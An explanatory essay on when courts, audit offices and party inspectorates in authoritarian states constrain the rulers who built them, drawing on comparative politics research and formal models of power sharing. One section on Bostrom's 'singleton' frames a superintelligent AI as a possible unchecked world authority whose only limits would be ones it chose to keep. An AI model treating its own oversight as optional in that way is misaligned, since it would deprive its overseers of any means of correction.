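# When courts, auditors and inspectors constrain the authoritarian rulers who created them

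## What counts as a check that a ruler builds on itself?

Authoritarian rulers often set up courts, audit offices and inspectorates, and often promise that these bodies will work without interference. Some have gone on to overrule the ruler who created them. Others have constrained only his ministers, governors and mayors. Telling the two kinds apart takes care, because both issue decisions, punish officials and claim to be independent. A ruler here means the person or group that holds final power in an authoritarian state, such as a president, a king, a party's top committee or a council of generals.

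### Authoritarian regimes and who can restrain the leader

Political scientists mostly define an authoritarian regime by how its leaders come to power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, count a government as autocratic if its leader took office without reasonably fair, competitive elections or lawful succession to an elected leader. They also count elected governments that later changed the rules to limit competition, and countries where the army allowed elections but banned popular parties or dictated policy in important areas. By this definition, they found 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. A regime can outlast its leader. When assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, took over, and the same group went on governing by the same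 rules.

The researchers sort regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leader and the security forces. In a military regime, the leader is an officer whom other officers can restrain. In a single-party regime, which they call dominant-party, control lies with a party organisation that can at times hold the leader back. In a monarchy, it lies with the royal family. In a personalist regime, one man, who may be an officer, decides on policy and appointments, and no party or officer corps is strong and united enough to stop him. A ruling general can therefore head either a military or a personalist regime. To decide which, the researchers looked at factors such as who controlled the security services and whether the leader had killed or jailed other officers.

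Officers in military regimes quite often remove a leader while keeping the regime in place. In any given year, the leader of a military regime has between about a 16 and 20 per cent chance of losing power, depending on the data, while the chance that the whole regime falls is about 13 per cent. In monarchies the two rates are about 5 and 2 per cent. In personalist regimes they are close together, because the regime tends to fall with its leader. Of ousted personalist leaders, 69 per cent then face exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of ousted leaders in dominant-party regimes. But colleagues who can depose a leader may still be unable to hold him to a rule while he stays in office.

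Classifying a regime also takes judgement. Scholars long treated Chile under General Augusto Pinochet, from 1973 to 1990, as a clear case of one-man rule. Barros started from that view in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, but concluded that the commanders of the navy and air force had successfully defended collegial rule, in which several people govern and none can change the rules alone.

### What courts, auditors and inspectorates do

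A constitutional court can annul laws and government acts that conflict with the constitution. Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of constitutions in force give some body this power, including many in countries that are not democracies. In continental Europe, according to the OECD, a single court outside the ordinary court system usually has this power. Elsewhere, the supreme court or ordinary judges have it.

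A state audit office checks how ministries, provinces and state companies spend public money, and reports what it finds to the ruler, to parliament or to the public. Most offices can only report, but some have other powers. Chile's Comptroller General, as Barros describes, could also review whether the executive's decrees were lawful and constitutional.

A party inspectorate investigates members of the ruling party for corruption, disobedience and other breaches of party rules, and can expel them or refer them to prosecutors. Where one party fills almost every senior post, its inspectorate has a reach into government that few courts have. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China both built such inspectorates, alongside state inspectorates that watched officials in their government jobs.

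### Constraint and monitoring

Imagine a country that one president rules alone. In a provincial town, the mayor steals from the road budget. An inspector from the capital goes through the accounts and jails the mayor. In the same year, the president signs a decree giving the country's main port to his son-in-law. The port's owners go to the constitutional court, which annuls the decree, and the president, though furious, hands the port back.

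An inspector who tells the ruler what subordinates are doing, or disciplines them on the ruler's behalf, is monitoring. Judges constrain a ruler when they stop something he wants and he complies although he would rather not. The inspector may well be braver and more honest than the judges, but the distinction doesn't depend on that, or on the rank of the person punished. An inspectorate that brings down the defence minister because the president has tired of him is still monitoring. It would be constraining the president if it arrested his son-in-law over his objections and the arrest stood.

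One reason so many of these bodies exist is that they help rulers monitor their officials. Ginsburg and Moustafa point out in *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics* that authoritarian rulers find it especially hard to learn what their officials are doing, because they have suppressed the newspapers and interest groups that would otherwise tell them. Moustafa (2014) makes the same point in *Law and Courts in Authoritarian Regimes*, drawing on the political scientist Martin Shapiro: each appeal against a local official gives those at the top information that the official would have kept to himself. A court can be busy, popular and independent of local officials without ever constraining the ruler.

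Telling constraint from monitoring in a real case means asking whether the body decided against the ruler on something he cared about, whether he could have overridden the decision, and whether he complied.

A decision against the government proves little if the ruler did not mind it. Cameron (2002), in *Judicial Independence*, defines power as a causal link between what someone wants and what happens, and his method for detecting it can be applied to the port. Suppose that the president, a foreign bank and the judges each have a view on the decree. If all three want it gone and it goes, an observer cannot tell who brought it down. If it goes when only the bank wants to keep it, the observer can rule out the bank, but the president may have got his way directly, the judges may have decided, or either may have shaped the other's opinion. If, in another case, the president and the judges want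 opposite things and the judges prevail, only the judges' power explains both results. If further cases follow the same pattern, Cameron would call the judges independent of the president.

In Egypt under Mubarak, the Supreme Constitutional Court undid socialist-era economic policies in dozens of rulings. Ginsburg and Moustafa argue that these rulings helped the regime, which wanted to drop the policies without directly fighting the people who stood to lose. The rulings would still be recorded as defeats for the state in a simple count. The court also reined in abuses by the executive, but it never ruled on challenges to the emergency laws or to military trials of civilians, on which the regime's dominance rested. Those were core interests, meaning what a ruler needs to stay in power, such as control of the army, security trials and the succession. A regime that wants credit for respecting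 the law has to lose now and then, so it may willingly accept small defeats.

Asking whether the ruler could have overridden a decision shows why it stood. If he could have reissued the decree the next morning without consequences and did not, he may not have cared much. If he could have done so only by splitting the army or frightening off investors, those consequences restrained him and need explaining. If he had no means of overriding the decision, somebody else held a share of final power, as happens under collegial rule. Barros's book disputes the old argument that a dictator cannot bind himself because he can always change the rules or break them unpunished.

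Compliance needs to be checked separately, because judges have no troops or treasury with which to enforce their rulings. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, distinguish judges who decide cases according to their own views from judges whose decisions also take effect when officials would rather ignore them. They call the second quality influence. A ruler can comply in form only, as when the police free a prisoner on a court's order and arrest him again at the gate.

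Identifying such a check depends on knowing what the ruler wanted, which dictatorships hide. Barros reconstructed disagreements inside the Chilean junta from legislative files, which recorded the commanders' amendments and how far they agreed on a bill, and from verbatim transcripts of the junta's secret sessions, which a retired officer lent him. He writes that without the officer's help he would probably have made the same argument with considerably weaker support. Few other dictatorships have left researchers comparable records.

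### Autonomy, scope and independence on paper

A body's autonomy is how far it decides cases without instructions from above, and its scope is the range of people and subjects it may examine. A ruler can grant much of one while limiting the other, and Ginsburg and Moustafa give examples of both combinations. Under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which ran Mexico for seven decades, the courts had wide formal authority but little autonomy, and the regime used them against the opposition. Under the Argentine military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, the courts kept more of their autonomy, but the regime sharply reduced their scope, and much of its violence never came before a judge.

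A body can check a ruler only if it has both autonomy from him and authority over matters that concern him. General Franco's Spain is the clearest case of autonomy without that scope. The sociologist José Toharia found that Spanish judges were fairly independent of the executive in their selection, promotion and tenure, but special tribunals ran alongside the ordinary courts and limited what those judges could rule on. A visitor to an ordinary courtroom in Madrid might have been rightly impressed without learning whether any judge could stop Franco. A body with scope but no autonomy also fails as a check, because it does what the ruler wants.

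Scholars distinguish judicial independence on paper (*de jure*) from independence in practice (*de facto*). The first consists of rules such as life tenure, fixed salaries and appointment procedures that involve several institutions. The second is how judges behave and what happens to their decisions. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton compared 13 measures and found that the two are at best weakly related across countries. Cameron notes that Argentine presidents fired high court judges at will despite legal prohibitions. Singapore's courts do very well on formal measures and have considerable autonomy in economic and administrative cases, but they do not constrain the government politically, because the ruling party has a commanding majority in parliament and can pass new laws or amend the constitution to sideline its opponents.

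Cameron concludes that formal protections are neither necessary nor sufficient, but he still thinks they have some use. When a ruler breaks a clear rule, such as a ban on dismissing judges, people who might object know that he has broken it and know that others know too. How much this helps depends on whether anybody can punish him, which is often uncertain in a dictatorship.

Even an institution that is independent of the ruler may not constrain him. Moustafa cites research by the political scientist Lisa Hilbink on Chile under Pinochet, where the ordinary judiciary was institutionally independent of the government. The Supreme Court controlled promotions, and its senior judges disciplined colleagues who departed from a narrow view of their job, so the government did not need to bully judges.

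### Why a silent court is hard to read

If a constitutional court sits for fifteen years and never rules against the ruler, its judges may be subservient. They may also be so formidable that ministers drop unlawful plans before anyone can challenge them. Or they may choose safe cases, so that the ruler always obeys them because they never order anything painful. The list of decisions would look much the same in each case.

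*From Guardian to Policy Maker* (Engst) discusses "autolimitation", in which a legislature censors its own plans because it expects a court to review them. Scholars have speculated that this deterrent effect is one of the main powers of European constitutional courts. But those courts work in democracies, where a government that defies the judges has to face voters and an opposition. The claim that a court deters a dictator therefore needs separate evidence.

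There is better evidence that judges avoid fights. Moustafa reports a study of Argentina under authoritarian rule in which the Supreme Court treated any issue likely to cause a major conflict with the executive as "political" and outside its remit, because the judges knew they would lose. After Ferdinand Marcos imposed martial law in the Philippines in 1972, two justices wrote that only a stronger force, not a court ruling, could prevail against a government that had established itself by force. Litigants make the same calculation and do not sue if they expect to lose, so awkward cases never reach the judges. This is why Ríos-Figueroa and Staton warn that a court offering "little constraint on government can appear to be highly constraining" if it picks its cases well.

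The rival explanations leave different evidence outside the list of decisions. Contradictory rulings by one judge in nearly identical cases suggest outside pressure. Cabinet papers in which a minister withdraws a decree because the court would annul it would support deterrence, and many sensitive petitions turned away on technical grounds would point to avoidance. For most dictatorships nobody has assembled such material, and Ríos-Figueroa and Staton note that even ordinary case data did not exist on a worldwide scale when they wrote. Without it, a court's silence is not evidence for or against its ability to constrain the ruler. The same is true of an auditor whose reports never mention the palace, or an inspectorate that never opens a file on the party leader.

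A test that looks for open conflict will miss a court whose mere presence kept a ruler within bounds. But treating every quiet court as a deterrent seems worse, because it would rank the most obedient courts among the strongest.

### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, as could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart. A singleton could also contain many independent agents with different goals, and its inhabitants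 could elect the people who govern it.

Bostrom thought that a singleton might solve problems that separate states cannot, such as arms races. He also saw that a bad singleton would lack the outside pressures and examples that can correct a badly run country today, which may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to emigration, suffer invasion or copy a better model from abroad. If an AI were a singleton, nobody outside it could enforce a limit on it, so any check would have to be one that it built itself or chose to leave standing. The closest historical record of rulers attempting this comes from authoritarian states, though even the most absolute rulers had to reckon with rivals, armies, foreign powers and their own deaths.

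## How can a ruler be held to rules that it can change?

In *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), published during France's wars of religion, the French jurist Jean Bodin argued that a ruler cannot bind himself. He defined sovereignty as the power to make law for everyone without needing anyone's consent. A king can live under another person's law, he wrote, but nobody can give a law to himself, because a command that depends on the will of the person it commands is not a command. Bodin concluded that a king who swears to keep his own statutes may set them aside once he thinks they are no longer just.

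Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that whoever can repeal a law can free himself from it whenever he likes, and so was never bound by it: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Setting a judge over the sovereign would not help, he argued, because a judge who could punish the sovereign would be the new sovereign and would need a judge above him in turn, and so on without end. On this view, the judges of a constitutional court in a dictatorship are either servants whom the ruler can dismiss or the new rulers.

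Bodin made one exception, for contracts. He held that a king must keep them, even those with his own subjects, because the other party has an interest in the promise. But he left their enforcement to God alone. Most modern replies build on this exception by identifying people who can punish a ruler for breaking his word.

Legal theorists call this puzzle the paradox of omnipotence. Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, compares it with the question of whether God can make a stone that he cannot lift, and describes the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's attempt to resolve it. Parliament's unlimited power might be "self-embracing", so that Parliament could use it once to limit itself permanently, or "continuing", so that Parliament could never give any of it away. British courts have mostly taken the second view. Law wrote that they would accept a statute taking Britain out of the European Union,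 whatever earlier parliaments had promised, and Britain left under such legislation in 2020. Both kinds of power are logically coherent, and which kind a ruler has depends on what judges, officials and soldiers will accept.

### England after 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked what a ruler loses by being free to change the rules. Seventeenth-century English kings extracted forced loans and seized bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping, so lenders charged the king higher interest than they charged his wealthy subjects. Fear of losing future loans did not always deter the king, especially when his regime's survival was at stake.

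In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Afterwards only Parliament could authorise taxes, and judges kept their posts as long as they behaved properly. Because the Crown could no longer cheat its lenders, they trusted it, and it borrowed far more at much lower interest. The French monarchy accepted no such limits, could not raise money for war on the same scale, and ended in bankruptcy and revolution. North and Weingast concluded that the new institutions let the government commit credibly to respecting property. A commitment is credible when others can believe it because breaking it would leave the ruler worse off than keeping it.

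Law points out that the settlement moved unlimited power from the Crown to Parliament, which could still make or unmake any law. In this account, Parliament showed restraint because its members represented commercial interests with property to lose.

Historians have also attacked the account itself. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution*, agree that most of the changes took place, including the rise of parliamentary sovereignty, but argue that a shift in the balance of power changed how England was governed. In their account, ministries drawn from political parties took the initiative from the king's private advisers. They reject the claim that the Revolution mattered because it made promises credible, citing the historian Anne Murphy, who found the new government's financial promises no more believable than the old government's. Others attribute the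 later fall in interest rates to victory in war, lobbying by creditors or a maturing market in government debt.

The older view still has defenders, who base it on more specific powers. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) lists these powers, drawing on the political scientist Gary Cox. Parliament approved budgets for one year at a time, and the old budget did not carry over if it refused a new one. It also controlled the army's money, so a king who tried to govern against Parliament would soon have been unable to pay his soldiers. Even on this reading, Parliament imposed the limits on the Crown with the help of an invading Dutch army. So although the case is decent evidence that limits can make a government richer, it does little to show that a ruler will choose them.

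### Why a leader might want supporters who can depose him

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) gives a reason to choose them. The "court" in the paper is a royal court, where a leader's main supporters regularly meet, rather than a bench of judges.

Myerson imagines an island that yields an income to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler must defeat each one in battle with the help of captains, who lose something by fighting. The side with more captains is more likely to win. Between battles the ruler can govern without the captains, so he is tempted not to pay them, and no outside authority can make him pay.

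A captain fights only if his expected pay covers the cost of fighting, and he is paid only if his side wins. The lowest wage he will accept is the cost of fighting, multiplied by the sum of the discount rate (how much less people value money that comes later) and the rate at which challengers arrive, and divided by the chance of victory. In Myerson's example, fighting costs each captain 5, the discount rate is 0.05 and a challenger arrives on average every five years, a rate of 0.2. With an even chance of winning, the wage is 5 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 2.5 a year. Thirty captains cost 75 a year, which leaves the ruler 15 of the 90 that the island yields.

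Suppose first that the leader answers to nobody. If cheating had no consequences for him, nobody would believe his promises or fight for him, so Myerson assumes that a captain who is cheated will leave, but that the other captains will not find out. Each captain the leader drops saves him a wage and makes him slightly weaker, while the rest carry on at the old pay. Against rivals with 30 captains, a leader who had promised 2.5 to each of 30 men would do better to keep only about 21. Captains can foresee this and, because a smaller force wins less often, would want higher wages, which would make dropping them even more tempting. In the example, an absolute leader cannot recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

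If the captains can meet, they learn from one man's complaint, or even his absence, that something is wrong. Myerson calls the court weak if they can then all refuse to fight for a ruler who cheats, but cannot remove him. A ruler who cheated would still collect the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrived, which is worth 360 in the example. Paying 30 captains honestly is worth only 100 to him, once the 15 a year he keeps is discounted for time and the risk of defeat. He would therefore cheat, and because the captains know this, they stay at home.

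In a strong court, a ruler who cheats loses his supporters' confidence, a challenger appears at once, and the ruler ends up with nothing. He therefore pays, because he keeps 100 if he does and zero if he cheats. This leader can recruit 30 captains, and if every contender has a strong court, a leader without one cannot raise any force against them. Myerson finds that this holds unless extra captains add very little to the chance of winning. A leader gains by giving his supporters the power to bring him down, because he could not have recruited them otherwise.

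The captains have no reason to raise false alarms, because an honest captain's future pay depends on the others' trust. The arrangement does not need Hobbes's endless chain of judges, because it places nobody above the ruler. Each captain deserts because he expects the others to. Myerson, following David Hume, argues that the ruler's power also rests on such expectations. When two peasants reach a ripe field, each would rather harvest it than give way, but would rather give way than fight. If the ruler names one of them, that man harvests and the other gives way, and each does best to obey because he expects the other to. Repealing a law is also a command, so it works only if people expect one another to follow it, which Bodin and Hobbes took for granted.

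A written constitution can gain force in this way. If a leader publicly followed it while gathering support, his supporters may take a later breach as a sign that he would treat them the same way. This protects only people whom the supporters regard as their own, and the ruler can rob outsiders without losing support. Myerson notes that English common law began to develop around 1160, when Henry II needed to assure the former followers of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally, and that its guarantees reached more of the population only later.

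Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are the awkward cases because both terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson replies that an established tyrant can sow so much suspicion that nobody dares to act with anyone else, but that he could not have recruited his first followers if they had expected him to rule that way. Those followers must therefore have misjudged him. Myerson thinks the secure privileges of the Soviet elite after Stalin's death are closer to the normal pattern. His argument explains why supporters should be careful at the beginning, but it also implies that a ruler who gets past that stage, and can stop his supporters from trusting one another, may escape the constraint.

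### Seeing a breach and being able to punish it

Dictatorships are secretive, and allies often cannot tell whether the leader is cheating them or money has run short. *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) argues that parties, legislatures and advisory councils ease this problem because regular meetings let allies check what the dictator is doing. This can also help the dictator, since better-informed allies are less likely to rebel over a breach that never happened. But the paper argues that sharing power works only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If the dictator becomes much stronger than they are, the institutions stop working or collapse.

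Knowing that a ruler has broken a promise is different from being able to punish him. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not any author's model, shows the difference. Suppose the ruler gains g = 10 by breaking a promise, and the rest of his rule is worth V = 100 to him. His allies act together against him with probability c, and if they do, they remove him with probability s. His expected loss from breaking the promise is c × s × V, and the promise holds when that loss is at least g.

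| Situation | c | s | V | Expected loss | Against a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies are isolated from one another | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 4 | He breaks the promise |
| A court alerts them all at once | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 40 | He keeps it |
| A court alerts them, but he is near the end of his rule | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 | 8 | He breaks it |
| Nobody can remove him | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | He breaks it |

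With s at 0.8, the promise starts to hold when c reaches 0.125, so a court can matter without making rebellion likely. It doesn't need to command troops either, because a public ruling can raise c by spreading shared knowledge of a breach, an effect Cameron credited to clear rules.

The result is fragile in other ways. An emergency can raise the gain from cheating far above 10, as it did for kings who needed money for a war. A dying ruler has little left to lose. If nobody can remove the ruler, s is zero and no amount of information helps. Such a ruler might still face losses that the calculation leaves out, as when lenders stop lending, but these can hold him to a promise only if he needs what the other side provides.

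Much therefore depends on where s comes from. Meng (2019), in *Accessing the state*, observes that nearly all autocracies have institutions on paper. Between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time, a legislature 85 per cent and a constitution 93 per cent. Yet 44 per cent of leadership changes in that period were not peaceful, and 61 per cent of the parties that ruled between 1946 and 2010 did not outlast the founding leader's death or departure.

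Meng argues that institutions restrain a leader only when they move real power to people who could replace him. A vice-president, or a minister of defence or finance, can use the office to gather money and followers and in time become a plausible challenger. In her model, a leader bargains with a rival over two periods. If the leader takes office weak, he cannot buy off a strong rival with money alone, because the rival expects the payments to stop once the leader has settled in. Giving the rival a post that will make him dangerous later makes the promise of later payments believable. A leader who starts out strong does not need to do this. Even a leader who expects to become strong may accept the constraint if he needs it to survive the first period.

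Cameroon, one of her two cases, shows how dangerous such a post can be. Its constitution made the prime minister the president's successor. When President Ahmadou Ahidjo resigned in 1982, his prime minister, Paul Biya, succeeded him. Ahidjo kept the leadership of the ruling party, but Biya forced him into exile within a year.

Courts do poorly by this standard because their members rarely become challengers. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Beatriz Magaloni doubts that courts or legislatures can easily restrain a dictator, because they will serve the interests of whoever appoints them. She looks instead to a ruling party that controls access to office, so that the dictator no longer decides alone who gets promoted. Meng and colleagues are a little more hopeful about courts, because a ruler who ignores or closes one may frighten off investors and lose legitimacy.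 But they also describe a Catch-22 in which a ruler's promise to respect institutions is credible only if those institutions are already strong. After Sudan's president fell in 2019, the army promised elections within 39 months. The generals faced no penalty for breaking that promise, and the military was still in power in 2022.

The clearest example they give of courts holding an authoritarian government to its limits involves a court that the government did not control. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party kept control of state governments across the American South by suppressing votes, using force and drawing electoral boundaries in its own favour. Those governments still had to obey the United States Supreme Court when it struck down whites-only primary elections in 1944, because the consequences of defying the federal government would have been too severe. Because the state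 governments were not sovereign, Hobbes's problem did not arise for them.

Giving a challenger, such as a defence minister, the power to punish broken promises also lets him stage a coup against a ruler who has broken none. Paine builds this danger into a model and finds that sharing power does not unambiguously solve the commitment problem. Meng and colleagues conclude that a calculating ruler will share power only if his rivals could hurt him if he refused, would hold back if he agreed, and would leave him enough to make the bargain worth accepting. Many rulers will not face these conditions, and they can be expected to set up institutions that distribute money and jobs without limiting their own power.

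### What a council's voting rule can do

If the people who could replace the ruler already sit with him in a council, the next question is how many of them must agree before he can act. *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2022) examines whether unlimited power is itself what people fight over, whereas Hobbes thought that people need an all-powerful sovereign to stop them fighting.

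In their model, a king sits on a council with several other members, each of whom owns property. In every period, any member may fight for the throne. Fighting destroys the property of everyone who takes part, and the losers leave the council. Whoever is king afterwards may propose to expel some members and take their property. Members are chosen for expulsion at random, so the king cannot make a deal to spare a particular member. The council votes on the proposal, and a set number of votes against will block it.

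Members who are not on the king's expulsion list do not object to it, so the king can always expel one person fewer than the number needed to block him. In a council of nine under majority rule, five of the eight ordinary members must object to block the king, so he expels four. A member who stays out of the fighting still has an even chance of being expelled, while a member who fights might win the throne. If the property is valuable enough, everyone fights in every period. Li and colleagues find the same result for every rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, the person the king wants to expel can veto the proposal, so the throne is worth nothing and nobody fights for it.

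The model then lets the council change its own voting rule by a vote under the existing one. A unanimity rule lasts. Under any weaker rule, the outcome depends on who may propose the change. If the king can propose it, he proposes dictatorship, and the other members approve because they expect to fight for the throne anyway and would rather fight for a bigger prize. If an ordinary member can propose it, the council moves to unanimity. The right to propose a rule change can therefore matter more than the number of votes needed to pass it. Chile's junta, whose commanders defended collegial rule according to Barros, comes close to such a council.

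Li and colleagues also add judges who must approve each expulsion. Under majority rule, these judges keep the peace only if persecuting a council member also hurts them, because they belong to the same close-knit elite, and if they cannot join the council later. Otherwise the king can buy their approval. Life tenure helps here by removing the hope of promotion, though it is usually defended as protection against a ruler's revenge.

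The model assumes that a king who loses a vote obeys it, which Bodin and Hobbes doubted. Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, drops this assumption. His ruler promises a level of tax and later wants to raise it. He can bribe members of a legislature to agree, or ignore their vote and repress those who opposed him. Members have a reason to resist because one of them may replace him if he falls. A constitution constrains the ruler by making both bribery and repression harder. Requiring more votes to pass a proposal makes bribery more expensive, but it also lets fewer opponents block the proposal, so the ruler has fewer people to repress. Under unanimity, a single opponent can block a proposal, and the ruler may find it easy to repress one person. Bandeira therefore finds that majority and supermajority rules can constrain a ruler but unanimity cannot.

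The two models disagree because they assume different kinds of ruler. Giving every member a veto protects best when the king already accepts the result of a vote, while a ruler who might send soldiers to the chamber is better constrained by strength of numbers. Bandeira adds that the rules may fail where the economy is poor or the political class is weak, and that secret voting undermines them. His results may help explain why constitutions that work in one country often fail when another copies them. Both models are simplified, and neither paper tests its model on data from real councils.

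### Binding oneself against one's own mistakes

Promises to lenders, captains and council members are meant to convince somebody else. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster studied a different reason for giving up freedom. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, but knows that their song will make him steer onto the rocks. He has his crew stop their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. He expects his judgement to be worse later, and makes sure he won't be able to act on it. Elster insisted that the constraint must come from outside the person's own mind, since a private resolution to ignore the song would give way.

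A ruler may want such protection too. According to Plutarch, Antiochus III wrote to the cities of his empire telling them to ignore any order from him that was contrary to the laws and to assume he had given it in ignorance. This could stop a hasty or badly advised order, which the king would be glad to see stopped, but not one that he confirmed in a second letter. Hobbes's argument is therefore strong when a ruler has changed his mind but weak when he has made a mistake. A body that catches only mistakes helps the ruler but does not constrain him.

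Elster had compared constitutions to the ropes that bound Ulysses, with a people in a calm moment giving up powers that it might abuse in a panic, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he withdrew much of the comparison. He now thought that people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as political opponents or later generations. He quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster also pointed out that Ulysses could rely on ropes and a crew, while nothing outside a society can hold it to its earlier decision, apart from international bodies with real powers. Constraints that do hold may be dangerous in an emergency that nobody foresaw, a problem that Law calls overcommitment. In Law's view, scholars who worry about rulers who cannot bind themselves have overlooked it.

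The story of Ulysses fits an autocrat better than a whole society, because an autocrat is one person and can distrust his own later judgement. But Ulysses' crew followed his earlier order partly because the wax in their ears stopped them from hearing the later one. A ruler's judges and ministers can hear him, so they will follow the earlier order only if they have a reason to prefer it.

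## Why do dictatorships create courts that can rule against them?

The wish to reassure powerful allies explains only a few of the courts that dictatorships run, because judges rarely have followers who could replace a dictator. Ginsburg and Moustafa identify five everyday functions that courts serve for a regime: controlling the population, making the regime look lawful, disciplining officials and rival factions, reassuring investors and helping it drop unpopular policies. They argue that each function depends on judges having some real autonomy. A ruler who wants these benefits may therefore have to accept some rulings against him.

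### What courts do for a regime

Every state uses criminal courts to keep order, and a dictatorship can also use them against its opponents. This function, social control, requires the least judicial autonomy. In Stalin's show trials, officials decided the verdicts in advance and used the trials to teach the public a political lesson. Under Brazil's military government, judges deferred to the officers, and the officers sent political cases through the regular courts. Repression became routine and less deadly than in Argentina, where the generals kept their violence out of court. *Judicial Independence in Illiberal Regimes* (Olsowski, 2023) reports a similar pattern in the Philippines under an elected but illiberal government. Olsowski inferred judges' independence from their dates of appointment, and areas with independent judges had more extrajudicial killings than areas where the judges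 probably favoured the government. Autonomous judges seem to obstruct repression more than they aid it, so the general claim about autonomy fits social control badly. Ginsburg and Moustafa make a better point, that even a harsh regime gains some respectability by repressing through the law.

Courts can also help an elite control elected politicians. In Turkey, a secular elite used unelected judges against an Islamist-controlled parliament, and in Iran the clerical elite did the same to elected reformers.

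Courts can lend legitimacy to rulers who have not won an honest election. When Marcos imposed martial law in the Philippines, he told the public that the courts would carry on as before and that the Supreme Court would enforce "checks and balances" on his new government. Judges in Pakistan repeatedly, if reluctantly, declared military takeovers lawful. Rulers may also seek legitimacy abroad. In the nineteenth century, Western powers justified their unequal treaties with Japan by calling its legal system barbaric, so Japan's nationalist leaders put law at the centre of their reforms. But courts persuade no one if the ruler obviously controls the judges. Ginsburg and Moustafa quote the historian E.P. Thompson, who wrote that laws open to gross manipulation "will mask nothing, legitimize nothing".

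Courts also help a ruler discipline his officials, because lawsuits bring their misconduct to his attention. This works only if the judges are independent of the officials they judge, though they need not be independent of the ruler. Likewise, a court can settle disputes between factions only if each faction believes that the others do not control it. Chile's Constitutional Tribunal gave the commanders of the armed services a place to settle such disputes. Moustafa cites a study of 71 cases between 1950 and 2002, which found that ruling coalitions often used constitutions to divide power among themselves, and that the regimes that did so tended to last longer. But coalitions that already get on well may find it easier to agree on a constitution, so the constitution may not be what kept them in power.

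Investors need a promise they can believe, which lenders to English kings lacked, and a court where owners can challenge the government helps to provide one. Its judges must be independent of the ruler, at least where money is concerned. Regimes that live on natural resources, as in Saudi Arabia or Myanmar, can do without broad investment and so don't need to make such a promise. Others can use international arbitration instead. Moustafa describes research on Sudan showing that it lets a regime protect foreign investors without strengthening its own courts.

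Rulers also use courts to abandon promises of cheap bread and secure jobs, as Mubarak did in Egypt. When judges strike down one of these policies, the ruler can claim that he is only obeying the law. For this to work, the public must believe that the judges decided independently, or it will blame him anyway.

Courts given autonomy for any of these purposes can also become a means of challenging the ruler. A government that boasts of the rule of law gives litigants a standard to hold it to, and activists who lose a case still win publicity for the abuse they challenged. In Pakistan in 2007, Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry resisted General Pervez Musharraf's attempt to remove him, with the support of the lawyers' association. Musharraf then suspended the constitution and moved against the courts and the lawyers. *Judicial Institutions and the Problems of Control and Power-Sharing in Authoritarian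 Regimes* (Aguilar Fernández and Rios-Figueroa) calls independent courts double-edged because rulers create them to serve their own interests, but the judges' work involves protecting rights, which affects whom the ruler can repress and how.

### Fair judges for foreign investors in China

In *Tying the Autocrat's Hands*, a study of China, Wang argues that authoritarian rulers respect the law when they need the cooperation of organised groups that own valuable assets, can move them elsewhere and lack political connections. A foreign manufacturer fits this description. It can build its next factory in another country, and it has no contacts on the provincial party committee to call when a local customer refuses to pay. An investor with such contacts can settle the matter privately and has less need for an honest judge.

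Wang found that regions with many foreign investors enforced the rule of law better than regions where Chinese investors predominated. Russell (2017), reviewing Wang's book, describes its comparison of two similar provinces, Guangdong and Jiangsu. Guangdong has more foreign investment, and foreign firms there have driven reform of the courts because they want to compete on equal terms. Wang compared state spending on the courts in each province. Foreign firms might also choose places whose courts already work well, and a comparison of two provinces can't rule this out, though Wang also used statistical methods meant to separate cause from effect. Wang calls the result a partial rule of law, in which judges decide commercial disputes fairly but not political ones.

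*Persistent Overhaul or a Quick Fix*, a 2025 conference paper, suggests that this fairness varies with the need for foreign business. It compares parts of China that suffered trade losses at different times. As losses grew, courts showed less favouritism towards local parties. Provinces that depended moderately on American markets reformed their courts most thoroughly. The quality of judging improved only where reform was comprehensive, and temporary measures had no lasting effect. Judges also became more likely to side with foreign plaintiffs after a trade shock, which the paper interprets as a signal to investors. But judges who favour foreigners because the state needs foreign money are carrying out a policy rather than deciding autonomously.

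The Chinese state openly links its legal system to foreign investment. *Rule of law strengthens business environment* (Du 2025), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, describes a stable, transparent and fair legal environment as a core advantage in attracting foreign investment, and credits Xi Jinping's guidance for its development. When a judge in Guangdong orders a well-connected local company to pay its foreign supplier, the national leadership probably gets what it wants. The ruling would constrain the leaders only if they had wanted the company to win.

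### Secure rulers and frightened rulers

The five functions exist in most dictatorships, yet only some rulers give judges much autonomy. Scholars disagree about whether secure or insecure rulers are more likely to do so.

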